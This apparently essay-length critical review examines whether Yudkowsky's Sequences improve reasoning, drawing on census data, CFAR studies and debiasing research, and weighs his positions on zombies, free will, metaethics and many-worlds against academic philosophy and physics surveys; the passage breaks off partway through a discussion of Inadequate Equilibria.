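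If everyone reasoned correctly and the two halves were alike, the average for both events together couldn't be higher than the average for the cuts. The average for both events was higher among respondents as a whole, which suggests some of them made the mistake, but lower among Sequences readers. This is the most favourable direct evidence for the essays, and the contrast with everyone else is larger than the organiser's comparison suggests.

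The result is still fragile. About 45 readers answered each version, and chance often produces a gap as large as their 3.6 points. The difference between readers and everyone else is about ten points, which would occur by chance roughly once in thirty tries. But the organiser compared six groups on this test, ran other tests as well, and called the exercise a fishing expedition. People who had been in the community for more than five years failed the test, although many of them must have read the essays too. An average below the limit also doesn't show that each reader reasoned correctly, because some people's low answers can offset other people's mistakes.

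Even if the result is real, it may show only that readers recognise a puzzle the essays describe by name. The organiser tried one test that was harder to recognise. Four questions, scattered through the census, asked people to compare the value of LessWrong, money, IQ points and AI chatbots. The organiser multiplied each person's answers together to get an implied price for LessWrong, then compared it with the price that person had stated. The two prices would match if the person's values were perfectly consistent. The median gap was a factor of 33 for all 73 people who answered, and 38 for the 36 who had read nearly all of the Sequences. The questions weren't quite comparable, so these figures mostly show that neither group did well.

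All of these comparisons also suffer from selection bias. People who read so many essays about reasoning were probably unusual before they started, and a census can't separate the effect of the essays from the traits of the people who finish them.

### CFAR's study of its workshops

CFAR's workshops teach much of what the essays describe, but in person and with exercises. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR researcher Dan Keys compared participants' answers to a survey shortly before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who took the first survey, 135 took the second.

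The largest gain was in how often people said they used effective approaches to projects, such as planning for obstacles (d = 0.45). They were also more likely to find their emotions helpful (0.41) and were more satisfied with their work (0.36). Happiness rose a little (0.19). Income and hours worked did not clearly change.

The study provides very little evidence on whether participants reasoned more accurately, and Keys acknowledges that this wasn't its focus. It included short tests of calibration, anchoring and framing (the effect of a question's wording on the answer). Each question went to half the participants before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so nobody saw it twice. But this split made the samples too small for Keys to detect these biases even before the workshop, so there was no way to measure an improvement.

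A fourth question was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Anne is married. The share who got it right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. In 2012, 46% of LessWrong members had answered correctly, compared with 14% of participants in an earlier psychology study, but the members may have been good at such puzzles before they found the site.

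The study had no control group. Keys argued that the gains probably weren't ordinary personal growth, since people who took the second survey after fifteen months hadn't improved more than those who took it after six. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out that people signed up at a low point, or that they wanted to believe four days and a large fee had been worthwhile. Almost every measure that improved was self-reported.

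CFAR ran a randomised trial in 2012, with 15 applicants admitted and 17 kept as controls. A year later it saw no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise, though two personality measures improved. CFAR also interviewed participants on intellectual topics and scored their reasoning. It dropped this measure, the closest to what defenders of the essays claim, because the scores were unreliable. It didn't write up the trial at the time because the sample was too small to reveal much, a decision Keys later called a mistake.

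### Experiments on debiasing and forecasting

Psychologists have much better evidence about whether training in general can reduce biases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was small, at 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39) on a scale almost identical to d. The reviewers judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of misleading results, so the true effect may be smaller.

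*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' informal account of the review, reports that educational games worked better than lectures and that practice with immediate feedback seemed to be the key. This training worked well on overconfidence but had little effect on confirmation bias, which Yudkowsky spends much of the second book trying to cure. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) reports a result more favorable to the Sequences: teaching students about a range of biases helped most.

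Some single experiments found larger effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video about three biases. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced each bias by at least 19% both times. Watching a video is more like reading an essay than playing a game is, so the video results are some reason to expect a benefit from reading alone.

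Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that had followed people for at least two weeks or tested them outside the training, and found only twelve. Benefits often lasted eight to twelve weeks, the longest anyone had checked. In one study, a video taught the definitions of biases better than three games did, but two of the games reduced the biases more immediately afterwards. By twelve weeks the games had lost that advantage. In another, people who practised spotting the same mistake in different situations were better at statistical problems four weeks later, whereas those who learned definitions and general strategies did not clearly improve.

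Only one of the twelve studies tested whether people used the training when nothing reminded them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without telling them it was related to the training. Some had played a debiasing game up to 52 days earlier, and others would play it later. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2019) reproduces in *Training to reduce cognitive biases*, trained students were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution. Korteling and colleagues give 19% and treat it as the share of students who benefited, which is a different measure. They also suggest that the students may have learned only one technique, looking for evidence against a hypothesis. That would still be useful, and Yudkowsky teaches it too.

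The most encouraging result comes from a more recent paper, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that a college class reduced some biases by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, and that the effect lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. So lasting improvement seems possible, at least with a suitable course.

Forecasting tournaments test something closer to what newcomers to AI risk need, because the questions are about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) gave some forecasters in a US government tournament less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of the untrained. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning*, a later paper, lists this among the studies in which training improved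 judgement, in some cases for as long as three months.

An improvement of 6–11% would lower a score of 0.213 on the LessWrong census by 0.013 to 0.023, which is too small a change for the census to have detected. The organiser's result is therefore compatible both with the essays being as effective as a proven forecasting course and with their having no effect.

### Whether knowing about biases can make people worse

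Training might also give people better excuses for ignoring their opponents. Yudkowsky raises this concern in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He recalls telling his mother that when experts are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He added that she should apply this to her own opinions too, but she was delighted and planned to use it constantly. He also cites a study by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, in which people who knew more about politics were more biased when judging arguments, because they could find more reasons to reject the ones they disliked.

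The concern is plausible. Korteling and colleagues note that people spot biased reasoning in others more easily than in themselves, and remain confident in their own judgement even when they know about their biases. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the belief that one is less biased than one's peers. Several of the training games were designed to reduce it, and most of them did, with the effects lasting eight weeks. In one experiment, neither the game nor the video affected it.

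Training doesn't usually make people reason worse, at least when it deals with the blind spot directly. But most of these experiments used problems that participants had no stake in. A reader who is already worried about AI can attribute a sceptic's disagreement to any of dozens of named biases, with no instructor to ask whether the same biases affect the reader. Yudkowsky's warning may help, but readers can know it without applying it to themselves. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who have read the Sequences judge opposing arguments more fairly or less.

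### What a proper test would need

To test whether the essays improve reasoning, researchers would have to recruit people who hadn't read them and randomly assign each person to read the Highlights, spend the same eight hours on a course with practice and feedback, or do neither. The comparison with the course matters because newcomers have limited time and there is already evidence that an hour of forecasting training helps.

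The tests should include dozens of forecasts on subjects the essays don't cover, and some problems that participants don't recognise as tests of bias. Participants should also judge equally strong arguments for and against something they believe, which would show whether the training had merely made them better at dismissing opposing arguments. The researchers would need to publish their plan in advance and test people again after a year.

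Such a study would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, each group needs about 230 people. If only half of those assigned the essays read them, the average effect falls to 0.13 and each group needs more than 900. Sempere faced the same difficulty when planning a trial of ESPR, a summer programme that teaches rationality to talented students. With 20 to 30 students a year, even a well-run trial would take years to produce a useful answer.

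An online trial of the Highlights wouldn't have that limit, since the essays are free and thousands of suitable people have never heard of them. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments*, the census organiser proposed more forecasting questions, another conjunction test and a version of Asch's conformity experiment. These could make the comparison between readers and non-readers more precise, but without random assignment they couldn't show that the essays caused the difference.

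## What academic philosophers make of the essays

Specialists can also check the essays' own reasoning, much of which is philosophy. Yudkowsky offers answers to questions about consciousness, free will and ethics that philosophers still argue about. Few academic philosophers have written about him at length, and most of their comments are in blog posts and discussion threads.

A philosopher might object that one of Yudkowsky's arguments fails, that somebody else made it decades earlier, or that few philosophers accept its conclusion. Critics often confuse these objections, but an old argument can still be sound. Specialists' disagreement with a view is some evidence against it, but only weak evidence when they are divided, as they are on all three subjects.

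In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,800 philosophers, mostly at English-speaking universities, answered questions about which views they accepted or leaned towards. The other answers to each question were undecided or didn't fit the options.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The mind | Physical | 51.9% |
| | Not physical | 32.1% |
| Zombies | Not even conceivable | 16.4% |
| | Conceivable but not possible | 36.5% |
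| | Possible | 24.4% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism | 59.2% |
| | Real, and incompatible with determinism | 18.8% |
| | Doesn't exist | 11.2% |
| Morality | Realism | 62.1% |
| | Anti-realism | 26.1% |

### The comparison with Quine

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, argued in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) that LessWrong's standard views had belonged to a movement within academic philosophy for half a century. He meant the naturalism of W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher who thought philosophy was continuous with science, and was bad philosophy where it wasn't. Discussions of naturalism about knowledge usually start from Quine's 1969 paper "Epistemology Naturalized", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*. Quine wanted philosophers to stop looking for a foundation beneath science and to study how people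 actually get from sensory input to a picture of the world, a study he was content to leave to psychology.

Using science to justify science looks circular. Quine and Yudkowsky give much the same answer, that people can examine their minds only with the minds they already have. Muehlhauser found other similarities between the two men. Both reject the idea that human choices escape ordinary causes, distrust long arguments about the meaning of vague words, and would often rather show that a traditional question is confused than answer it. Muehlhauser admitted that most philosophers work differently and rely heavily on their intuitions about imaginary cases.

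Yudkowsky replied that LessWrong was not a branch of academic philosophy. He said he had invented his positions when he needed them for his work on AI, then searched online for "the philosophical nearest neighbor". Some ideas were so simple, he said, that reinventing them was easier than looking them up and modifying them. He also thought the points he shared with Quine were too basic to be interesting. He wanted to know which processes in the brain make people ask a philosophical question, and he doubted that Quine's followers had worked that out. Muehlhauser accepted that Yudkowsky had reached his views independently, but still thought they belonged with Quine's.

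Critics still commonly complained that LessWrong had "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy. Against this background, Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, describes offering bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents for ideas that Yudkowsky or Scott Alexander had presented as their own.

Reinventing an idea can leave readers worse off, although it doesn't make the idea false. Established positions in philosophy have drawn decades of published objections, and a reader who encounters such a position as one man's discovery may not know those objections exist.

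### Consciousness

The most systematic use of zombies against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is by the philosopher David Chalmers, according to the entry on zombies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a world with the same particles as ours, in the same places and moving in the same way, but where nobody has any experiences. His argument, in outline, is:

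1. People can conceive of this world without contradicting themselves.
2. If they can, the world is possible, at least under different natural laws.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone don't guarantee that anyone is conscious, so consciousness is something more than the physical facts.

Nobody in this debate thinks that zombies actually exist. The question is whether the description makes sense.

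In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky first argues that being able to imagine zombies doesn't show they are possible, because the idea may contain a contradiction we haven't noticed. For example, "All odd numbers are prime" holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails at 9. It can be extremely hard to work out whether a long list of even simple true-or-false statements could all be true together, and a world of zombies is far more complicated than that.

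He then looks for the contradiction. People can attend to their own awareness and say "I am aware that I am aware", so awareness seems to have at least one physical effect, which is that people talk about it. But a zombie would say the same words. Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same books about consciousness, for the same physical reasons, and be wrong. Chalmers had seen this problem himself and called it "at once delightful and disturbing".

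Yudkowsky set out the argument more formally in his follow-up, *Zombie Responses*. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. The zombie world contains every cause of everything observable, including whatever makes people say "I think, therefore I am".
2. When people focus on their own awareness, their inner voice soon reports it, and they can repeat the report aloud.
3. So awareness seems to cause what the inner voice says, and the inner voice can move the lips.
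4. "Consciousness" means this awareness, or whatever makes people say they have it.
5. The zombie world therefore contains consciousness.
6. By definition, the zombie world doesn't contain consciousness.

Step 3 is an observation about human minds and could be wrong, so Yudkowsky concludes only that the zombie world is very probably impossible.

Chalmers answered in the comments that these were really arguments against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, and that this was "a much easier target". He thinks zombies are possible but doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. In his view the zombie argument leaves two other options open.

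Interactionism is the view that a non-physical mind affects the body. Suppose that pain makes a certain neuron fire and you shout. An interactionist can describe a second world in which the same neuron fires at the same moment and you shout, but you feel nothing. In that world, the neuron fires because of some other law or without any cause. The second world contains zombies, even though pain has effects in ours.

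The other option, Russellian monism, starts from the idea that physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself. If its inner nature is conscious, or is the raw material of consciousness, then consciousness helps cause its behaviour. In a zombie world, particles would behave the same way but have a different inner nature.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Zombies! Zombies?* that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. If pain makes a neuron fire, he argued, a world containing all the causes of the firing also contains pain. A world with only the "physical" causes would be incompletely described, and its zombies would write papers on consciousness "for literally no reason". He was less sure about Russellian monism. He argued that the view would be no different from epiphenomenalism if an electron could lose its conscious nature and still be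 a real electron, but he admitted a related question still confused him.

Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky first claims that the zombie world contains every *cause* of what people do, whereas Chalmers's zombie world copies every *physical fact*. For an interactionist, who thinks some causes aren't physical, these are different worlds. Yudkowsky needed to show a contradiction, and a neuron that fires for no reason is very strange but not contradictory.

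Yudkowsky's inference from zombies to epiphenomenalism comes close to working if we add the premise that every physical event in our world has a sufficient physical cause, as most scientists assume. That premise rules out interactionism, so someone who believes in zombies must choose between epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism. Some physicalist philosophers agree with him, arguing that believers in zombies can't really escape epiphenomenalism.

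Yudkowsky has less excuse for an error near the start of the essay, where he calls "epiphenomenalism" the standard term for the view that consciousness is extra-physical. Epiphenomenalism is only one version of that view. Chalmers corrected him in 2008, but the book's version of the essay still contains the error. The book also includes Yudkowsky's reply to another philosopher, Richard Chappell, but not his exchange with Chalmers.

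### Chappell's objections

Chappell is a fairer target for Yudkowsky's argument because he is sympathetic to epiphenomenalism. He replied that Yudkowsky had shown zombies to be strange but had not found a contradiction. Yudkowsky had also said that if experience has no effects, it is a miracle that what people say about experience is true. Chappell answered that a natural law could guarantee that people's words match their experience, and that such a law would be no more miraculous than the constants of physics.

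In *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky conceded that he had chosen the word badly but stood by his point. He argued that an epiphenomenalist must assume that experience exists, that people's talk about experience has a separate physical cause, and that some law makes this talk true. Each extra assumption lowers the theory's probability. This is his strongest argument against Chappell, although it makes epiphenomenalism improbable rather than impossible.

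Chappell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a zombie can be wrong. Chappell thought that a zombie's words mean nothing, so it is no more reasoning badly about consciousness than a chirping bird is. Yudkowsky imagined one AI that prints a map of Texas and another that flies there and checks whether the highways are where the map shows them. The map is accurate or inaccurate whether or not either machine is conscious. If this kind of accuracy is enough for a belief to be right or wrong, zombies have beliefs too, and their beliefs about their own experience are false.

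Chappell later attacked the fourth step of the formal argument. He argued that words don't have to refer to whatever makes us say them, because people can talk about things that have no effect on them. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the *idea* of a unicorn does affect people who talk about unicorns. That is true, but when people discuss the weather in the year 2200, they mean the weather itself, which hasn't affected anyone yet. Chappell seems right that the step fails as a general rule.

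It is more plausible as a rule about knowledge. If experience has no effect on the brain, it is hard to see how the brain that types a philosophy paper could know about experience. Chalmers answers, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that having an experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves the physical author of the paper with no good reason to write it. Philosophers still disagree about this, and his position is respectable.

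### The 2023 dispute

In August 2023 an undergraduate who wrote a philosophy blog argued on the EA Forum that Yudkowsky was "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong". The three main examples were zombies, decision theory and animal consciousness. On zombies, the critic made the same point as Chalmers, and added that anyone who misunderstood the argument this badly shouldn't have dismissed the people who accept it.

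Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought philosophers openly claim that zombies prove epiphenomenalism, only that they were confused about what the thought experiment shows. He cited the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that zombies must be subject to "the causal closure of the physical", meaning that physical events in their world have only physical causes. But this condition applies to the zombies' world, and it doesn't follow that ours meets it. The critic pointed to another passage, according to which believers in zombies may be interactionists about the actual world. Yudkowsky's defence also fits poorly with his original sentence about the standard term.

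A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken and far too confident, but called the error "quite subtle" and had seen much worse confusion from undergraduates. Others noted that three examples can't show that someone is *frequently* wrong. In a saved copy of the list of links under *Zombies! Zombies?*, the critic's post had 44 points on the EA Forum and −11 on LessWrong. The low LessWrong score may reflect loyalty to Yudkowsky, but many readers also disliked the post's insulting tone.

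The charge of overconfidence is fair here. Yudkowsky called the zombie argument a candidate for "the most deranged idea in all of philosophy", while misdescribing what its best-known defender believes. But more than half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey share his conclusion that zombies are impossible, although most of them, unlike Yudkowsky, accept that zombies are conceivable.

### Free will

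Yudkowsky sets free will as an exercise. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), he asks readers not to argue about whether it exists but to explain what happens in the brain of someone who finds the question puzzling. A good explanation should leave nothing further to be puzzled about. His own solution, spread over several later essays, is roughly this:

1. A decision is a process in the brain, and the brain is physical.
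2. To decide, the brain lists the actions it could carry out if it chose them, predicts the results and compares them.
3. It can't know which action will win until it has finished, so it has to treat all of them as open.
4. People picture themselves and physics as two separate causes of what they do. If physics settles everything, nothing seems left for them to settle.
5. But people are part of physics, so physics settles what they do by way of their deciding.

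A satellite navigation system illustrates the second and third steps. It finds three roads that take 20, 25 and 40 minutes, and picks the first. It would pick the same road every time it ran with the same data. Yet it has to examine all three, and the 40-minute road, which it *could* have chosen, really is different from a road with a collapsed bridge, which it never listed. On Yudkowsky's account, the human sense of having options is much the same. It is accurate in this limited way, but it doesn't mean that the laws of physics leave the outcome open.

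Compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a determined world, is the majority position in the survey. Yudkowsky prefers the joke name "requiredism", because he thinks choice and responsibility require some determinism. If a decision didn't depend reliably on someone's reasons and character, it would hardly be that person's decision. The philosopher R. E. Hobart had already defended the same idea in 1934, in "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It".

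Yudkowsky doesn't claim much credit for that part. During the argument about Quine, he compared the denial of uncaused choices to grade-school arithmetic and said he had seen the point at about fourteen. He thought his real contribution was explaining the mental process that produces the puzzle. He wrote that he had seen that kind of thinking elsewhere only in Gary Drescher's work, though he had heard it was also in books by Daniel Dennett that he hadn't read.

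Drescher, an AI researcher, published a very similar account of choice before Yudkowsky did. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher distinguishes between a machine that follows fixed rules for each situation, such as a thermostat, and a "choice machine", which predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best result. He argues that a choice machine really chooses, even though it is fully determined.

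In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett, one of the best-known compatibilists, considers chess programs running on a deterministic computer. He thinks it still makes sense to ask whether a program could have castled, and that one finds out by varying the circumstances slightly and seeing what it does. For Dennett, "could" describes what a system is able to do across a range of similar cases, whereas Yudkowsky is more interested in how the system labels its own options while it is deciding. The two accounts fit together well, and Dennett adds a long explanation of how evolution produced creatures with such abilities.

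Philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism wouldn't accept that the question no longer needs an answer. Peter van Inwagen's well-known argument is that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, neither of which is up to us. Yudkowsky explains why people might find this convincing, but explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. For example, scientists can explain how the brain comes to believe there is a tree outside the window even when the belief is true. His explanation is more persuasive in the case of free will, because the process he describes would produce the feeling of undetermined choice whether or not any choices were undetermined. Even so, it doesn't settle whether people whose actions are determined deserve punishment, which is what many philosophers most want to know.

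An old difficulty also applies to the view that people could have done whatever they would have done if they had chosen to. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she chose to, but she may be incapable of choosing to. Yudkowsky's account would have to explain why her brain doesn't list that action, or why listing it isn't enough.

His explanation is also a claim about psychology, and Muehlhauser remarked that, as far as he could recall, Yudkowsky had cited none of the relevant science. In a relevant 2007 study, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely determine every decision. 86% of participants said that people there could not be fully responsible for their actions. But when they described a man in that universe who murders his family, 72% said he was fully responsible. Whether people see a conflict between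 determinism and responsibility evidently depends on emotion and on how concrete the case is. A process that lists options doesn't explain this difference, so it can be at most part of the reason people find free will puzzling.

The theory is a plausible guess that nobody has tested properly, and it defends a popular philosophical position. Dennett presents the same ideas and answers the objections at greater length.

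### Metaethics

Yudkowsky's essays on what "right" means are the hardest of the three groups to follow. He worried afterwards that he had failed to get his main point across, and he tried again from a different angle in 2012. Some readers on LessWrong said they couldn't find a single coherent theory in them. The most natural reading is:

1. What a mind prefers depends on how it is built, and no argument would move every possible mind.
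2. When people call an action right, they judge it by a complicated standard that includes happiness, freedom, fairness and much else, together with the ways they would correct their judgements if they knew more and thought for longer.
3. "Right" refers to the result of that idealised calculation. It doesn't mean "whatever I now want".
4. Moral claims can therefore be true or false, and people can be mistaken about them, even though the universe contains no moral standard independent of minds.

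The third step explains why he speaks of a *fixed* computation. If a damaged calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, the sum is still 5. In the same way, a drug that made everybody enjoy murder would change what people did, but murder would still be wrong, because the word "wrong" as we use it now refers to the standard from before the drug.

He also invents a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, though the creatures don't know this. They can argue sensibly about whether a heap of 91 is correct, and settle the matter when somebody divides it into seven heaps of 13. But they don't disagree with humans about ethics, because which heaps are prime and what is right are different questions, each with its own answers.

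Yudkowsky says the academic view closest to his own is the philosopher Frank Jackson's "moral functionalism." Jackson starts from common beliefs about morality, such as that cruelty is usually wrong and that people have a reason to do what is right. He imagines people debating and revising these beliefs until they settle into what he calls mature folk morality. "Right" then refers to whichever ordinary property best fits the role that this finished theory gives it.

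Jackson and Yudkowsky both treat moral facts as ordinary facts that are too complicated to state briefly, and both rely on an idealised version of present opinion. Jackson starts from a community's shared beliefs, while Yudkowsky starts from a calculation that human brains partly carry out. In the comments on *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Yudkowsky said that the philosophers' versions were "never quite exactly right" because they started from different premises and weren't designed for thinking about Friendly AI. Another commenter asked him what he found inadequate in Jackson's work.

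Chappell thought Yudkowsky's theory improved on the simple view that "right" means "what I want", because under it, murder would still be wrong if we all came to want it. But he argued that the theory only moves the relativism into the meaning of "right", which depends on the speaker's basic values. Someone with a serial killer's basic values would use the word for a different standard, and would be saying something true when he said "murder is right". Yudkowsky can reply that the killer doesn't mean what we mean by "right", but the killer can say the same about us.

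The philosopher David Lewis had considered a similar approach in 1989. He suspected that fixing a word's meaning by our actual attitudes makes the worry about relativism harder to express but doesn't remove it. Someone who read only the essays would not learn of this discussion.

One defender on LessWrong argued that if aliens in another universe value eating babies, that gives humans no reason to doubt that it is wrong, and that most people would be satisfied with a standard that all sane humans share. This position is reasonable, but it gives up many people's belief that the aliens would be making a moral mistake.

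The objection about disagreement is harder to answer. Chappell imagined two people, Bob and Jane, who disagree about abortion and would go on disagreeing whatever they learned. If their idealised standards differ, Yudkowsky's theory implies that they mean different things by "wrong" and so aren't contradicting each other, which seems false. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had made the academic version of this point in the early 1990s with "Moral Twin Earth", an imaginary planet whose people use "right" for a different property from ours. Most readers feel that we would disagree with these people about what is right, not merely use the word differently. If the planet's people used "water" for a different liquid, the same readers would see only a difference in meaning.

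Yudkowsky answers that human minds are similar enough for nearly all real disputes to be about the same standard, and that people make mistakes about what it implies, much as the pebble-sorters did about 91. That may be true of Bob and Jane, but it is a claim about human psychology and he can't guarantee it. Leibo and colleagues reject the same assumption when they criticise his 2004 proposal for a superintelligence. Another reader had a worse worry, that "right" would refer to nothing at all if a typical person's values don't become consistent under reflection. People would presumably still use the word and mean something by it, though.

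Chappell still objected that, on this view, people could know in advance that their own deepest values were right, simply from how the word "right" gets its meaning. Defenders answered that nobody knows their deepest values perfectly, which leaves plenty of room for error. That answer gives people a reason not to think they are infallible in practice, but it doesn't allow for what many philosophers think is possible, that even someone's deepest values could be wrong.

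These objections are serious, but most of them also apply to Jackson's theory and others like it, and every theory in this area faces serious objections. It is hard to say how popular Yudkowsky's view is, because he has accepted both "realist" and "cognitivist anti-realist" as labels for it. In the PhilPapers survey, 69.3% of philosophers favoured cognitivism, the view that moral statements can be true or false. On a more detailed question, about 32% favoured the kind of realism in which moral facts are natural facts, and about 21% favoured constructivism, in which moral truths depend in some way on people's attitudes or reasoning. Yudkowsky's view has something in common with both.

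The case for AI risk doesn't depend on this theory. Even if some moral facts are true regardless of what anyone wants, a machine could know them and not care, unless understanding morality is enough to make any rational mind behave morally. Some followers of Kant believe it is, but Yudkowsky and many moral realists disagree.

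## What the essays teach about science and academia

Yudkowsky's impatience with philosophers is part of a broader attitude to academic experts. He explains it in *Science and Rationality* (2017), LessWrong's collection of the essays that follow his series on quantum physics, including "Science Isn't Strict Enough" and "Faster Than Science". He admires what scientists have discovered but objects to the rules they use to decide what to believe, which he considers slower and weaker than probability theory applied well.

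Yudkowsky describes the rules of science as requiring a new theory to make a prediction that its rivals don't make, and then pass the test. He thinks this is slow, because the existing evidence may already strongly favour one theory. He also thinks it is lenient, because a scientist may hold almost any opinion that no experiment has refuted, whereas a given prior and given evidence allow only one correct probability.

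Yudkowsky doesn't want to replace laboratories and journals with lessons in Bayes' theorem. In *The Dilemma* (2008), he describes science as a rebellion against wise men who thought they could understand the universe without looking at it. If only experiments count, nobody has to trust a theorist's judgement, and nobody can add angels to a theory because they seem elegant. According to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of the next essay, *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, scientists have to gather overwhelming evidence because the rules have to work even if scientists aren't rational.

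So the rules should stay, but someone who reasons well may sometimes reach a conclusion before the rules allow it. It is hard to know whether one reasons well enough to do this, especially for people who reason badly.

### Many-worlds as the test case

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which the rules of science and the rules of probability clearly gave different answers, and he found one in quantum physics. Physicists describe an unobserved particle by a wavefunction, which can spread over several states at once, such as two positions. The Schrödinger equation describes how the wavefunction changes, but anyone who measures the particle finds it in one place.

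In the usual Copenhagen interpretation, as Yudkowsky presents it, the measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wavefunction never collapses. The physicist becomes part of the spread-out state, so one copy of her sees the particle on the left and another sees it on the right.

Both interpretations predict the same experimental results, so the ordinary rule gives physicists no reason to switch to the newer one. Yudkowsky thinks probability theory does, because many-worlds is simpler. He proposes writing each theory as a computer program and comparing the lengths. The program for collapse contains the same equation plus an extra rule for when the equation stops applying. In Solomonoff induction, the formal version of this idea, every extra bit of program halves a theory's prior. If collapse needs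 *k* extra bits, then:

odds for many-worlds over collapse = 2ᵏ × likelihood ratio = 2ᵏ × 1

The likelihood ratio is 1 because the two theories fit the evidence equally well. If the extra rule took only 20 bits to write down, which is less than three letters of ordinary text, many-worlds would be about a million times as probable. Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the number, but he thinks the advantage is so obvious that readers must choose between "rejecting the scientific method" and "embracing insanity".

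Yudkowsky's comparison of many-worlds and Copenhagen by program length is less clear than he suggests. A theory of quantum physics has to explain why some results are more common than others, and the Copenhagen interpretation includes a rule for this. If every result happens in some world, it is hard to say what "more common" means, and Yudkowsky admits elsewhere in the series that this puzzles him. If many-worlds needs an extra rule too, its program gets longer, and someone would have to write both programs to know which is shorter. The answer could also depend on the programming language.

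Physicists also have more than two interpretations of quantum mechanics to choose from. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey by the journal *Nature*, which emailed more than 15,000 researchers and also invited people at a conference. The question about interpretations drew 1,101 responses. The table shows the five main approaches.

| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Share |
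|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The particle takes on a definite state it didn't have before | 36% |
| Information-based | The observer's knowledge changes | 17% |
| Many-worlds | Every result occurs, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Bohmian | The observer discovers where the particle already was | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, under a modified equation | 4% |

Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The rest called it adequate, useful or the best they knew of. *Nature* later admitted wrongly grouping many-worlds with another interpretation, so the 15% may be slightly too high.

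In the 2024 LessWrong census, 218 people gave the many-worlds interpretation an average probability of 48.5%. This isn't directly comparable with the share of physicists who chose it, but the gap is probably real. Even if every physicist who chose many-worlds had been certain of it, the physicists who didn't choose it would have had to give it an average probability of 39% to match LessWrong's figure.

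LessWrong members don't all share Yudkowsky's view of many-worlds, though. In the census, a quarter of respondents gave it a probability of 20% or less, and only about a quarter gave it 75% or more. The census doesn't show whether those who favoured it got the idea from him.

In his first quantum essay, Yudkowsky warned readers that many scientists reject his "realist" reading, on which the wavefunction is part of the world, but he added that it was probably the majority view among theoretical physicists. In *Nature*'s survey 17 years later, 36% of respondents thought the wavefunction represented something real, and 47% considered it only a useful tool. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article with more of the results, 48% thought it meaningless to ask whether an unobserved electron passes through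 two slits at once. These figures include experimenters, so they don't quite refute his claim about theorists.

Yudkowsky's dissatisfaction with the Copenhagen interpretation has better support. Only 20% of survey respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum physics chose it. Many-worlds is a respectable position with distinguished defenders, such as the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, but the survey gives no reason to think that people who hold other views are foolish.

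Many-worlds is also a poor example for teaching people when to overrule experts, because nobody can check the answer. A reader who comes away convinced has practised being confident without learning whether that confidence was justified.

### When outsiders can beat the experts

Yudkowsky took up the question again in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts. He begins by arguing that an amateur who thinks a large company's shares are too cheap is probably wrong, because thousands of skilled traders would make money by noticing the same thing. But it is hard to bet against a house, so people who can see that house prices are foolishly high may have no way to profit by correcting them.

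He therefore advises readers to ask what would happen to a person who corrected the supposed mistake. He gives three main reasons why mistakes survive:

- the people who make the decision gain little by getting it right
- the people who know the answer can't convince the people who decide
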